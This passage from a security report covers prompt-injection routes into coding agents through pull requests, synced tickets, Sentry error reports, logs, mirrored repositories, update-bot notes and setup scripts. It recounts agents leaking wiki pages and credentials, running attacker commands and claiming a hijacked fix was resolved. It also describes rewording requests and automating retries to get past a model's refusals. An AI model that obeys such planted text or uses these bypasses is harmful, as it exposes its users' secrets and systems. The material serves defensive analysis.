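3. The reviewer asked an agent to review the pull request. The agent fetched the description through the MCP server, which returned the raw text, including the comment.
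4. Using the reviewer's credentials, the agent started a pipeline in a different project and read a confidential wiki page that the contributor could not open.
5. The agent posted the page as a comment on the pull request, where the contributor could read it.

If the contributor has access to project A and the reviewer has access to projects A and B, subtracting the contributor's access from the reviewer's leaves project B. Manifold took only a wiki page, but it says the same access extends to source code, secrets and work items. It also considers this gap in permissions normal, since reviewers are often more senior than the people whose work they review.

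Microsoft had already built a partial defence into the server, called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text. It applied spotlighting to the tools that return wiki pages and build logs but not to the one that returns a pull request, so the server marked the wiki page that the agent stole but not the text that the attacker wrote in the pull request.

The attack works only if a workflow feeds the description to an agent, the reviewer has more access than the author, and the agent can use its tools without asking for approval. Manifold tested with all approval prompts switched off. With prompts on, the reviewer might have noticed that an agent assigned to review one change was requesting permission to start a pipeline in another project. Manifold got the same result with GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. The Hacker News doesn't report a success rate.

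Neither of the 1970s models would have been enough alone. Under the low-water mark, reading the contributor's description would have removed project B from the run's compartments, so the agent could not have started B's pipeline. But the low-water mark lets a program read anything, and the agent could have created a new comment at whatever level the run had dropped to, so the leak could still have happened. Bell and LaPadula's rules would have stopped the leak, because a program that has read B's confidential page may not write where people without access to B can read.

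An attacker may also be able to use a work item instead of a pull request. Defra, the UK's environment department, warned in guidance now marked as deprecated that malicious text in a work item could override the instructions of an agent using this server. Manifold's demonstration didn't test this. More people would be able to try it, since Stakeholders can write work items but can't open pull requests.

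### Microsoft's response

Microsoft acknowledged and triaged the report, according to *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026). In its statement to The Hacker News, the company called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and did not say whether it would change the code. It pointed out that the attacker needs write access to a project and that a second person has to run an AI tool on the text. It advised customers to limit project access and review proposed changes before giving them to an AI tool.

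The first point is true, but a company gives write access to anyone who contributes code, including contractors. The advice to look first would not have helped Manifold's reviewer, who could have read the whole page without seeing the comment. It would help only someone who knew to inspect the raw text.

Microsoft had not fixed the flaw by 21 July 2026, when The Hacker News checked the server's source code and found the pull request tool still unprotected. It also found no corrected release and no entry for the flaw in public vulnerability databases. It is unclear whether Microsoft has fixed the flaw since. The nine posts on its *Azure DevOps Blog* from 26 October to 30 November announce no fix, but the change would be small and Microsoft could have made it without a blog post. A company that uses the server would have to check the code of the version it runs to find out.

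Meanwhile, more agents have gained access to Azure DevOps. In August, Microsoft (2026) announced the general release of a hosted version of the server, which customers can use without installing anything. Manifold had tested only the version that runs on a developer's own machine. It says the cause is in the server's code, not in how an agent connects to it. If that is right, the hosted version is vulnerable too, but nobody has reported testing it.

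A Microsoft engineer quoted in InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) says the hosted version's login system improves security because developers no longer keep an access token in a settings file, where it could leak, and the assistant gets exactly the developer's permissions. This helps against stolen tokens but does not prevent Manifold's attack, in which the agent never exceeded the reviewer's permissions. Claude Code could not connect to the hosted version when it came out, so teams using that agent stayed on the local version that Manifold had attacked.

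GitLab's own MCP server, generally available since version 19.5, also works across projects with each user's existing permissions, so the same gap between author and reviewer can arise there. One default is stricter, in that tools for reading wikis are off until someone selects them (GitLab, 2026). This would hinder an attack through a wiki page, but tools for code, merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) and pipelines are mostly on.

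### When the author and the reviewer have the same access

An attacker on the same team as the reviewer may gain no new data, because both can already read everything the agent can. Still, an author usually can't approve their own change. Many companies require a second person to approve a change before it is merged, partly to stop one dishonest employee from altering the product alone.

Microsoft (2026) reported in April that the hosted server had recently gained a tool for voting on pull requests. If a reviewer's agent has that tool and can use it without asking, hidden text in the description could make it vote in favour. Azure DevOps would record the vote as the reviewer's approval, and the two-person requirement would appear to be met although only one person had made a decision. Manifold did not demonstrate this attack, but it needs fewer steps than the theft of the wiki page and no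 access to a second project.

### Has an insider done this?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an employee or contractor using prompt injection against a colleague's agent. The Hacker News found no report of the Azure DevOps technique being used outside Manifold's tests, and the census of planted instructions covered only public repositories.

The absence of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A company may not notice such an attack, because the platform attributes the agent's actions to the reviewer, and a company that does notice may have no reason to publish it. To find out what happened, the company would have to compare the agent's record of its tool calls with what the reviewer asked for. The Hacker News suggests searching those records for pipeline runs in other projects, wiki reads, and comments posted during a review.

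Platform logs would often contain too little information to replace the agent's record. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarises a guide to investigating incidents on GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and Azure DevOps, written by two researchers at the security company Wiz. GitHub keeps its log of Git events, such as pushes, for only seven days, and GitLab does not log Git operations to its database by default. Of the four platforms, only GitHub can log API requests, the calls that programs such as MCP servers make, and a company has to switch this on before the incident.

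## How does text from customers and strangers reach agents through tickets and error reports?

A stranger with no account with a company can still get text into its private ticket tracker if the company's software copies it there. Support systems copy customers' emails, and monitoring tools collect error messages from customers' browsers. The text usually appears under the name of a program the company installed, so a developer or agent may mistake it for the company's own.

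### From a support email to a private repository

Suppose a stranger emails Dana's company to complain that an invoice won't load, and adds instructions for any agent that investigates. The support department answers customers in Zendesk, and the developers keep their tickets in Jira. Software called a sync integration copies text from one system to the other. Dana then asks her coding agent, which has the payments code open, to look into the ticket. The table shows how the stranger's text moves through a common arrangement, although products differ and an administrator can change much of it.

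| Step | Account shown as author | What the next reader may be unable to tell |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger emails the support address | The address in the "From" line | Whether the sender owns that address |
| Zendesk turns the email into a support ticket | The stranger, as a customer | Which passages the stranger wrote and which came from a forwarded email |
| The integration copies the ticket into Jira | The integration, or the support employee who escalated the ticket | Whether anyone outside the company wrote any of it |
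| Dana's agent fetches the Jira ticket through an MCP server | The integration, if the server passes on an author at all | Where a customer's words end and a colleague's begin |
| The agent changes the code and describes the change | The agent, or Dana | Whether an outsider's text influenced the change |

Copying a ticket into Jira loses the most information about who wrote it. In Zendesk, employees can see that a customer wrote the ticket, and their job includes treating customers' claims with some caution. In Jira, the same text appears among tickets that developers wrote for each other. An integration can print the customer's name at the top of the description or link back to the original, which helps a human reader. But the agent receives that name in the same text as the complaint, and a stranger could type a similar line naming Dana. Trail of Bits exploited the same weakness when it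 forged the labels around a GitHub issue.

The stranger may even be able to pose as an employee from the start, because the sender fills in an email's "From" line. Mail systems can check whether the sending server was entitled to use that address, but they record the result in the email's technical headers, which a ticket normally leaves out. A support system that recognises people by address alone could file the stranger's message under Dana's name.

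Grading the Jira ticket by its account would put the stranger's words at level 2, because an administrator installed the integration. If the copied ticket no longer identifies its authors, the only safe level for the integration's account is the lowest level of anyone who can write at the other end:

I(integration) = min I(author), over everyone who can write in the source system.

Anyone can email a support address, so the minimum is 1. This also lowers the grade of tickets typed by the company's own support staff, which is a significant drawback if they report most of the faults. The company could grade each ticket separately if the integration put the author's verified identity in its own field, which the email's text could not change.

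Companies often run these integrations in both directions so that support staff can tell a customer when the developers have fixed something. A comment that the agent posts in Jira may then reach Zendesk and the stranger's inbox. This gives the agent a way to send data out, the last part of the lethal trifecta, even if it has no general internet access. The data reaches the stranger only if the integration treats the comment as a reply to the customer rather than a private note.

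### Zenity's attack on Cursor

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* demonstrates an attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, through a planted Jira ticket. Cursor had access to Jira through an MCP server and to a repository containing secrets. Zenity Labs describes a route from a support email through Zendesk to Jira, but its tests begin with the Jira ticket. It calls the attack "0click" because the victim doesn't have to open a link or a file, though the developer still has to ask Cursor to handle the ticket.

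In the first ticket, Zenity Labs asked directly for the API keys in the repository, and Cursor declined on security grounds. Zenity Labs then rewrote the ticket to call the keys "apples". Cursor searched the repository, found a login token and sent it out. Cursor had the same permission to read secrets both times, so its refusal seems to have depended on whether the ticket looked like a request for them.

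In a second set of tests, Zenity Labs targeted files outside the repository. It put dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud service in the folder where developers normally keep them. Cursor rejected several attempts to reach them. The ticket that worked presented the search as troubleshooting. It contained an encoded passage that gave the credentials a nonsense name and described their location by the first letters of the folder and file names. Cursor decoded the passage, searched the machine and found the credentials. The External-File Protection setting was on but did not stop Cursor from reading files outside the project.

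Cursor could leak a secret in two ways. It could post the secret in a ticket comment that the integration might send back to the customer, or request a web page at an address containing the secret. In the credentials test, Cursor prepared such a web request to a site posing as a source of debugging information.

### Automatic approval

Cursor normally asks the developer before it uses a tool, but not in auto-run mode. According to Zenity Labs, the full attack requires auto-run, which is common because approving every tool call is exhausting.

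Its account of the credentials test is inconsistent about whether auto-run was on. It first describes auto-run as enabled, then says that it had switched auto-run off as a precaution and that the credentials would otherwise have been sent automatically. The safest reading is that Cursor found the credentials and was ready to send them, but a person still had to approve the request before it went to the attacker's site.

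That person would have had a fair chance of noticing, since the credentials were in the web address. A secret leaked in a comment would be harder to catch, because a developer who asks an agent to handle a ticket expects it to comment there. The developer would have to read the comment and recognise the secret.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that developers who must keep returning to approve actions may get used to approving them without review. NVIDIA still recommends asking for approval before each action that would break the agent's isolation, such as opening a network connection, and considers a single approval for all later uses inadequate. Developers are probably more likely to read a few consequential prompts than a prompt for every file search.

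### Cursor's reply, and what has happened since

Zenity Labs reported the problem on 27 June, almost certainly in 2025, and received a reply on 30 June. Its post doesn't give the year, but it cites an attack on GitHub's MCP server that Invariant Labs published in May 2025.

Cursor's team called this a known issue and said that MCP servers connected to untrusted data pose a serious risk. It advised users to review each server before installing it and to use only servers that access trusted content. It also recommended listing sensitive files in .cursorignore so that Cursor ignores them.

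The advice on servers is hard to apply to Jira. A company would naturally trust its own tracker, and the server might come from Atlassian, which makes Jira. But the same server can return one ticket Dana wrote and another a stranger emailed in, so approving or rejecting the whole server doesn't separate them. The advice on files is more practical, though Zenity Labs treats .cursorignore as a best effort rather than a guarantee. Cursor's team also offered it for secrets stored in a repository, and the cloud credentials were elsewhere on the machine.

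Zenity's tickets may no longer work, since models have changed a good deal since 2025 and most of those that Nakibly and Babo tested resisted planted instructions. But the general weakness remained in June 2026, when another security company reported that it had hijacked agents including Cursor through an error report.

### Error reports that anyone can send

Sentry is a service that collects errors from running software so that developers can fix them. When a web page fails in a customer's browser, the page sends Sentry a report containing a DSN, a key that identifies the report's project. The customer hasn't logged in to anything, and anyone can find the key in the page's source code.

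Sentry documents the key as safe to publish. Publishing it doesn't compromise confidentiality, because the key lets someone send reports but not read them. However, a stranger can use it to send a made-up report, which reaches the company's private error list by the same route as a report from a broken page.

On 9 June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) described how to use this route against a coding agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* sets out the steps:

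1. The attacker finds a company's DSN in the source code of its website.
2. The attacker uses it to send Sentry an invented error. The message and some field names contain formatting that will look like headings and advice.
3. A developer asks an agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry.
4. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server. The attacker's text now looks like part of Sentry's own template, including a section on how to resolve the error.
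5. The agent runs the command in that section with the developer's permissions.

In Tenet's tests, the command downloaded and ran a package that Tenet controlled, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. A hostile package could have taken cloud keys, GitHub tokens and private repository addresses from the same machine.

The support email started with an identifiable sender, even if the integration later dropped the name, but an error report has no human author. The agent reads a record from a monitoring tool, and the only identity attached to it is the company's own website.

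The developer's request also makes the attack easier. An agent asked to fix an error often needs to run diagnostic tools and install packages, so the attacker's instruction to run a command looks like a normal part of the job, whereas an agent that only labels tickets has little reason to run one. Tenet found that agents ran the command even when their instructions were to ignore untrusted data, possibly because they took the advice to be Sentry's.

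### What Tenet's numbers measure

Tenet reports an 85% success rate, but the press accounts disagree about which agents it covers. Infosecurity Magazine gives it for the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* also describes it as a result across several agents. The news site Forkast gives it for Claude Code alone. None of the three gives the number of attempts, so the margin of error is unknown.

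The company also found 2,388 organisations with a key that could be used to send Sentry invented errors. Only those that let an agent read their Sentry errors are exposed to this attack, and the count does not show how many do. A longer search would presumably have found more organisations, because websites that use Sentry normally publish the key. Forkast reports that 71 of the organisations, about 3%, appeared in a ranking of the million most popular websites, so most were probably small.

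Tenet's claim that more than 100 agents acted on its reports is the best evidence that the attack works outside a laboratory. Tenet's post describes the testing as controlled, with confirmed cases ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread counts organisations instead of agents, and reports that assistants at more than 100 of them had run the test package by 17 June. If Tenet sent a report to all 2,388 organisations, 100 would be about 4% of them, and the share would be higher if it contacted fewer. This is compatible with an 85% success rate, because an agent can only succeed or fail after somebody has asked it to read the report.

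These are Tenet's own numbers, and the company sells protection against this kind of attack, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Still, a package that contacts its owner when it runs is fairly direct evidence, and more than a hundred executions are hard to dismiss just because the 85% is reported without a total. CPO Magazine considered it unclear whether anyone had used the technique maliciously.

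Tenet's results probably differ for several reasons from those of Nakibly and Babo's replay, where the Claude models followed none of the planted instructions. Tenet designed its text to imitate a particular tool's output, whereas many attackers in the census wrote crude orders in the style of a system message. The replay took place months later, probably against newer models. It also covered only a first response, while Tenet's agents could carry a task through. The low success rate of attacks that strangers happen to post on GitHub is therefore only limited evidence that agents would resist a carefully written error report.

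### Sentry's response

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June, six days before publishing. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". It added a filter for one string from Tenet's demonstration, which an attacker can avoid by writing something else. CPO Magazine, citing the researchers, reports that Sentry recommends middleware, a separate program that checks the text before the agent receives it.

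Sentry has a reason to accept error reports without verifying the sender. A customer's browser must be able to report an error without logging in, so requiring a password would stop genuine reports as well as false ones. A key in a public web page can't verify the sender either, because anyone can read it.

But Sentry also controls how its MCP server presents a report to an agent. The server could separate the fields sent by the reporting browser from Sentry's own advice, and disable formatting in those fields so that a stranger can't create a convincing "resolution" section. Neither measure would make a model reliably ignore instructions, but they would remove the disguise that Tenet's attack relied on. The agent, or a program supervising it, could at least identify which text came from outside.

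### Logs, alerts and an agent that vouches for a stranger

At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, Tenet extended the method to other tools that developers and security staff trust. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes three variants.

One attack began at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic on its way to websites. The attacker sent a request that Cloudflare's firewall recognised as malicious. The firewall blocked the request, which protected the website, but it also recorded the text word for word in a log. When an analyst asked an agent to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the log and redirected the company's web domain to the attacker, then reported that it had resolved the problem. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code.

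Another variant, much like the Sentry attack, used Datadog, a monitoring service that also has keys meant for web pages. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys on the internet and could use one to plant a false diagnostic alert, which led Claude Code to run a command and send out cloud credentials.

In the remaining variant, the stranger's words passed through two agents. Sentry's own agent, Seer, studies errors and proposes fixes. Tenet sent a report containing a false fix, which Seer adopted as its own proposal. The coding agent trusted Seer and ran the attacker's code. By then, a filter looking for customer text in the original report might have found nothing to remove, because the dangerous advice was now in Seer's answer. The low-water mark would have kept Seer's proposal at level 1, however Seer phrased it.

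Tenet also used one AI session to devise an attack on another. The attacking session learned something from each refusal about the wording the target would accept, and kept revising until the target complied. Zenity Labs had done much the same by hand when Cursor refused to look for API keys. An attacker can test an attack on their own copy of a popular agent and send the company only the version that worked, so the refusals may never appear in the victim's records.

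Some claims about scale need more caution. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. SecurityWeek reports that a similar proportion use Cloudflare and a similar proportion use Datadog. A company that uses either product is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads the logs or alerts and has permission to do something harmful.

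### Requests that bots and workflows pass on

A small program can obscure who wrote a piece of text as easily as a commercial integration can. Kings_Herald is a game bot on the chat service Discord. Its users can suggest features, which the bot files as GitHub issues, and its owner has a coding agent implement them. In September 2026 the bot filed a request for a new command. The issue contained hidden instructions for the agent to make the command also award a million points to the person who had requested it, and to keep this secret during review. The hidden text also suggested encoding the user's name in the code.

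GitHub could identify the account that opened the issue, but the person who wanted the points had written to a bot on another service. The attack didn't need a technical flaw, because the project normally treated users' requests as specifications, and the backdoor was one of those requests. A human developer might have accepted the command and refused the points, but only after noticing that they were separate requests that benefited different people.

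Copying a message to another platform can also change what people see. An HTML comment typed into a Discord message is visible there, but when a bot copies it into a GitHub issue, GitHub hides it from anyone reading the page. A Discord moderator and a GitHub maintainer may therefore see different requests even if the bot copies every character exactly.

Nakibly and Babo, who found the issue in their census, do not report that the owner's agent built the backdoor. None of the five models complied when they replayed the issue. It was still online in November. Only game points were at stake, but a company that turns customers' feature requests into work for an agent has the same arrangement and something more valuable to protect.

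Snowflake, a cloud data company, similarly had a workflow that copied issues from public GitHub repositories into its internal Jira tracker. The workflow was vulnerable to shell injection, in which a program inserts someone's text into a command without marking it as data, and the computer runs part of the text as a command. Unlike prompt injection, this doesn't require a language model to read the text. Nakibly and Babo excluded 30 items of this kind from their findings because the attackers were targeting the workflow, not an agent.

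A developer can reliably prevent shell injection by passing the issue's title to the command as a separate value, which the shell treats as text whatever it contains. There is no equivalent way to make a language model treat an issue only as text. Fixing the command also doesn't stop a stranger's issue from being copied into Jira, where an agent with access to private code may read it.

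## How does public code and text get copied into private repositories?

Developers copy a lot of public text into private repositories themselves, because they want the code that comes with it. A company that builds on an open-source project also stores the comments, documents and agent instructions that outsiders wrote for that project. Like synced tickets, the copied text then looks like the company's own.

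### Mirrors, copies and imports

A mirror is a copy of a repository that software keeps up to date by fetching new commits from the original, or upstream, project. A company that wants to change the code makes a separate copy instead. GitHub doesn't allow private forks of public repositories, so the company usually creates a new private repository and pushes the upstream files and history into it. GitHub then shows no link to the original.

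A team may also vendor a single library, which means storing its files in a folder of the team's own project. According to GitHub's *About Dependabot version updates*, the update bot Dependabot opens a pull request that replaces the old vendored version with the new one.

Copying a repository with Git also copies its commit messages, which an agent may read to find out why a line of code exists. The Spanish research organisation Tecnalia has a copy of the public Renovate project on its GitLab server. One commit there, *docs*, still carries its original message and the name of its upstream author, HonkingGoose. GitLab marks the commit "Unverified", which refers to its cryptographic signature, not to the author's authority at Tecnalia. Git accepts whatever name and email address the author's computer supplies, so an upstream contributor could even commit under someone else's name.

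Git history doesn't include issues and pull requests, so a company that moves a project to another platform needs an import tool to copy them. Some tools may show old comments under the name of the employee who ran the import. The import also copies closed issues, including any instructions that someone planted in them.

Programs sometimes copy text that nobody has chosen. Nakibly and Babo found copies of a well-known jailbreak, a text meant to make a model ignore its rules, in automatically generated lists of repositories. The programs that build these lists import each repository's description, and one description contained the jailbreak.

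### One change on its way to the agent

Suppose a payments team keeps a mirror of an open-source library that prints invoices. An upstream contributor opens a pull request to fix long addresses that run off the page. The pull request includes a sample invoice for testing, and the invoice's notes field contains a request that any coding agent working on invoices skip the rounding tests.

Before merging the change, an upstream maintainer reads the code and runs the tests to check whether addresses now fit on the page and whether anything else has broken. The notes field affects neither, so the maintainer may skim it or take it for filler.

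That night the mirror fetches the change without opening a pull request, and nobody at the company reviews it. On Wednesday Dana asks her agent why an invoice total is off by a cent. The agent searches the code for "rounding", finds the sample invoice and reads the notes. It is the first at the company to read the sentence, and it can act on it.

Under Biba's low-water mark, the sample invoice is at level 1, and Dana's run is too once the agent has read it. The same is true of every other file that upstream authors wrote. If a company applied the rule strictly, its agent could hardly work on a project built on open-source code, so the company would need a way to raise a file to level 2 after a review.

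If the mirror had delivered the change as a pull request, Dana would probably have checked whether the code works, as the upstream maintainer did. To find text addressed to an agent, she would have to read the raw contents of comments, documents and test data, and consider what her own agent might do after reading them. Upstream maintainers can't do this for her, because they don't know what her agent is allowed to do.

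### Instruction files and templates

Some copied text is meant for coding agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined 22,854 popular, active repositories and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level of 6,006 of them (26.3%). The share was 40.8% for TypeScript projects and 13.0% for C projects. In 1,540 of the 2,388 repositories with both files, CLAUDE.md referred the agent to AGENTS.md, so changing one upstream file may change the instructions for several kinds of agent.

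A full mirror puts these files where an agent looks for the company's own instructions. Even well-meant instructions may cause harm there. An upstream project could reasonably ask agents to report every failed test in its public issue tracker, but if the payments team's agent did so, it might publish details of private code. The upstream maintainers' authority over agents working on their own project doesn't extend to Dana's agents.

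Nakibly and Babo found that the screenpipe project asks every agent to put a promotional header on files the agent creates, "even outside screenpipe repo". They classed this as steering an agent's writing rather than as an attack.

Pull request templates get copied the same way. The OpenHands projects use a hidden comment in theirs to tell agents not to edit the section where a person vouches for the testing. A company that copied the template would probably want that rule, but the comment would then appear in each new pull request under an employee's name.

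Changing the model won't necessarily make a bad configuration file safe. *GitInject* (2026) documents eleven attacks on agents in automated build pipelines, including injection through configuration files. Agents from all four providers tested were vulnerable to at least one class of attack by default, and the worst flaws came from how the pipelines handled credentials and configuration files.

A reviewer may also have trouble recognising a bad instruction. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) studies skills, which are instructions an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The researchers altered otherwise useful skills so that agents chose packages the attacker wanted during ordinary programming. Many legitimate skills also recommend packages, so a reviewer has to look for suspicious commands and also check whether the recommended package is a good one.

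### What update bots copy

Most projects use packages that other people maintain. An update bot checks for new versions and opens a pull request for each one. The pull request normally changes only a few version numbers, but its description is much longer because the bot copies in text from the upstream project to help the reviewer.

Dependabot, GitHub's own bot, includes release notes, commit details and entries from the changelog (a project's list of what changed in each version) in its pull requests, according to GitHub's *Dependabot pull requests*. The README for Dependabot's code lists what the bot looks up to do this, including the changelog text and the commits between the old and new versions.

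The rival bot Renovate gets the address of the source project from the package registry. According to Renovate's documentation, it then searches the project for releases and files with common changelog names, keeps the entries for the versions in the update, and embeds them in the pull request description. A company can switch this off. It can also have Renovate put the changelog in the commit message, which the documentation advises against because of the size. If the changelog is in the commit message, an agent could find the upstream author's words in the company's commit history years later.

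A package's author can therefore choose both the text and where Dependabot finds it. For Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, Dependabot follows a label in the image that names a source repository, according to GitHub's *Dependabot now supports fetching release notes and changelogs for Docker images* (2023).

*chore(deps): bump sanitize from 6.1.3 to 7.0.0* (2025), a pull request archived by ecosyste.ms, includes release notes written by the developers of Sanitize, a Ruby library. GitHub lists Dependabot as the pull request's author, with the author association "contributor". The notes appear under a line attributing them to Sanitize's releases, so a human reader can tell whose words they are, but a filter that checks only the account would treat them as Dependabot's and let them through. The same would happen with a customer's words in a synced ticket.

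Renovate and Dependabot both clean up the text they copy, mainly to prevent unwanted notifications and cross-references on GitHub. If they copied a username with its @ sign intact, GitHub could notify that person every time any company received the update. Links to upstream issues could fill those issues with references from strangers' projects. Renovate puts an invisible character after the @ sign and before issue numbers. RubyDoc.info's *Class* documents an older version of Dependabot's code, in which a component for links and mentions has a default mode and an "unsafe" mode.

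Dependabot's default mode may also help against hidden instructions. The component uses a text-processing library, CommonMarker, which by default leaves out raw HTML, including HTML comments. The component's code doesn't show which mode Dependabot uses for release notes. In either mode, an instruction in visible English would survive, since the bot copies the notes for someone to read.

### When an agent reviews the update

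GitHub advises anyone reviewing a Dependabot update to check that the tests pass, read the changelog and release notes, and then merge it. Companies can give this routine to an agent. In *dependabot-review* (2026), the security company Snyk audited a skill that does this. The skill tells the agent to fetch the upstream changelog and use it to decide what to do with the update. Snyk warned that this exposes the agent to indirect prompt injection and rated the skill medium risk.

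Larger updates give an agent more reason to read the upstream notes. *Update from Hell* (2026) tests coding agents on tasks drawn from bots' pull requests in which people also had to change the source code or tests. In one candidate task, Dependabot moved js-wacz from version 8.1.0 of the glob package to version 10.3.3. An agent adapting code to an update like this would naturally consult the notes, and it needs permission to change the code.

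Nakibly and Babo excluded items posted by known bots, so the low attack rate they found doesn't cover this route. Their census can't show whether anyone has planted instructions in release notes.

By default, only accounts with write access can start the GitHub actions that run Claude and Codex, but Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* found popular projects that also let Dependabot start the Claude action. Wiz showed that an attacker could use a Dependabot command to make the bot appear to have triggered a run on the attacker's own pull request. OpenAI has since removed Dependabot from the accounts its action trusts. In a private repository, the attacker would need to be able to open a pull request, but an upstream author can get release notes into the description of a Dependabot pull request without an account at the company.

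### A stranger's repository on a work machine

A developer may also download a public repository to try a tool or complete a test for a job application. The files never enter a company repository, but the developer's machine may hold credentials for all the private repositories they use.

In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network, demonstrated an attack on a developer in this position. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a repository that looked like an ordinary deployment tool. Its setup notes gave one command to install the required packages and another to initialise the tool. Until someone ran the second command, the tool stopped with an error message that repeated that command.

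The developer asked Claude Code to get the project running. Claude Code installed the packages, tried the tool, got the error message and ran the command in it. That command started a setup script, which fetched text from the attacker's DNS record and ran it. DNS is the internet's directory of names, and its records can hold free text. Running the text gave the attacker a command line on the developer's machine, with the developer's permissions. On screen, the developer saw only that the environment was ready.

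Hall and Engelbrecht say that the repository contained no malicious code and that every file would pass review. The harmful command was indeed not in the repository, and the attacker could replace it at any time without making a commit. But the script ran whatever the DNS record contained, and a careful reviewer should object to that, whatever command it held at the time. Hall and Engelbrecht report no success rate and describe no tests on other agents.

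The attack doesn't depend on an agent, since a person following the setup notes would have run the same command. The agent mainly removes the chance that a cautious person might open the script first. As in Tenet's attack through Sentry, running a command was part of the job, so little distinguished the attack from normal work. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show developers what a setup command will run, including any script it calls and anything that script fetches.

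### Code that runs before the first prompt

Before loading a project's settings, coding agents commonly ask the developer to confirm that the project is trusted. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (August 2026) showed that this confirmation alone can run a stranger's code, before the developer types a request.

In OpenAI's Codex, Datadog used a project settings file that listed a local MCP server. The server was the attacker's program, and Codex started it as soon as the project opened. In Claude Code, the settings file changed the list of folders the computer searches for programs. Claude Code runs Git at startup to learn about a project, and it found a program named "git" in the attacker's repository before the real one. The fake could then call the real Git so that everything seemed to work.

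No model had to read anything in either test, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would have made no difference.

Codex had a second check for hooks, which are commands that a project sets to run at particular moments. It computed a hash, or fingerprint, of each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user had approved that definition. The hash didn't cover the contents of any script the definition called, so an upstream author could later change the script without the user having to approve the hook again.

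Criminals already use related methods. Datadog cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust a project, and the code editor Visual Studio Code then ran a task from it. In another case, three malicious npm packages installed startup hooks for Claude Code that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

Datadog, which sells protection for coding agents, advises developers to open unfamiliar projects only in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. That is good advice for a stranger's repository but harder to apply to a company's mirror of a public project. A developer asked whether to trust a folder from the company's own server will naturally agree, although the public project's contributors may have written its settings file. Datadog didn't test mirrors, but a settings file would work the same way after copying.

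### Are popular projects reviewed well enough?

A well-known project is surely a safer source to copy from than a repository sent by a recruiter. A stranger can't merge a file into a popular project alone, and the census found very few attacks in such projects' READMEs. Many developers would say they copy only from popular projects, where plenty of people check each change.

But those READMEs are a small part of what a mirror copies. Review may also be less thorough than people assume. ThreatCluster's *AI Code Reviewers Exploited by Image-Based Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) cites a survey in which 73% of merged pull requests in active repositories had received no substantive review from a person or a bot. The figure deserves limited weight because it is second-hand and active repositories aren't necessarily popular.

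Even excellent upstream review can't remove text that the upstream maintainers want. Screenpipe's maintainers, for example, would approve its promotional header because it is their own. Popular projects are also more likely to have agent instruction files.

Some of what the company receives may never go through code review. Whoever stole Cline's npm token could publish a new version of a widely used program without a maintainer merging anything. Maintainers can also publish release notes without a pull request and edit them after the release. An upstream project's reputation is therefore better evidence that its code works than that its text is safe for an agent to read.

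### What pinning settles

Pinning means using one exact version of a project until somebody deliberately switches to another. The strongest pin identifies a commit by its hash, which changes if any file in the commit changes. A version tag is weaker because its owner can move it to another commit.

If the payments team had pinned its invoice library, Monday's change would not have reached the agent on Wednesday unless the team had decided to update. A pin also shows exactly which files a reviewer saw, though not what the reviewer was looking for. If Dana checked only that invoices print correctly and then pinned the new version, the pinned version would include the sentence in the sample invoice along with the fix.

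Pinning a repository to a commit also fixes only the files in that commit. In the 0DIN attack, a developer could have pinned the repository and still received a different command each day from the DNS record. Release notes and issues are outside the commit as well.

The team can't keep the same pin forever, because old versions accumulate known security flaws. Earlopain (2025) complained in *Exclude dependabot PRs from automated gem release notes* that Ruby's libraries get many Dependabot pull requests because they pin their build actions by commit hash or minor version. Each of these pull requests can bring in new upstream text. Dependabot can also group several packages into one pull request, so a single description may contain notes from several projects, and an instruction planted in any one of them could be enough to influence a coding agent that reads it.

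An agent that approves these updates therefore reads the newest outside text while deciding whether to accept the new version. Turning off Renovate's changelogs would keep that text out of the description, but the reviewer would also lose upstream warnings about breaking changes.

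## What happens when one agent can read both public and private repositories?

A stranger's text in a public repository can do harm in a private one if an agent works in both. Many companies have both kinds. The agent can read a stranger's issue in the public repository, then use its own credentials to open files in the private one. If it posts what it finds on the public issue, the stranger can read it.

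Suppose Dana's company publishes a library that customers use to connect their shops to its payments service. Customers open issues in the library's public repository to report faults, but the cause is often in the private payments code, so the payments team gives its triage agent a token that can read both repositories and comment on public issues. A stranger opens an issue about a failed payment and adds a question about the settings in the payments repository. The agent looks up the settings and answers the question in a comment on the public issue.

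Nobody has broken the payments repository's access rules. GitHub would still block the stranger from opening the repository, but the agent has permission both to read it and to comment on the issue. The rules control who can read the files but not where an authorised reader publishes them.

In the Azure DevOps case, the attacker was an insider who already had access to one project. A stranger starts with no private access, so they could gain everything private that the agent's token covers. If the company has 40 private repositories and the payments team uses one token for all of them, an issue posted in one public repository could expose all 40. Some of them may belong to teams that have never used an agent.

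### A salary in a public pull request

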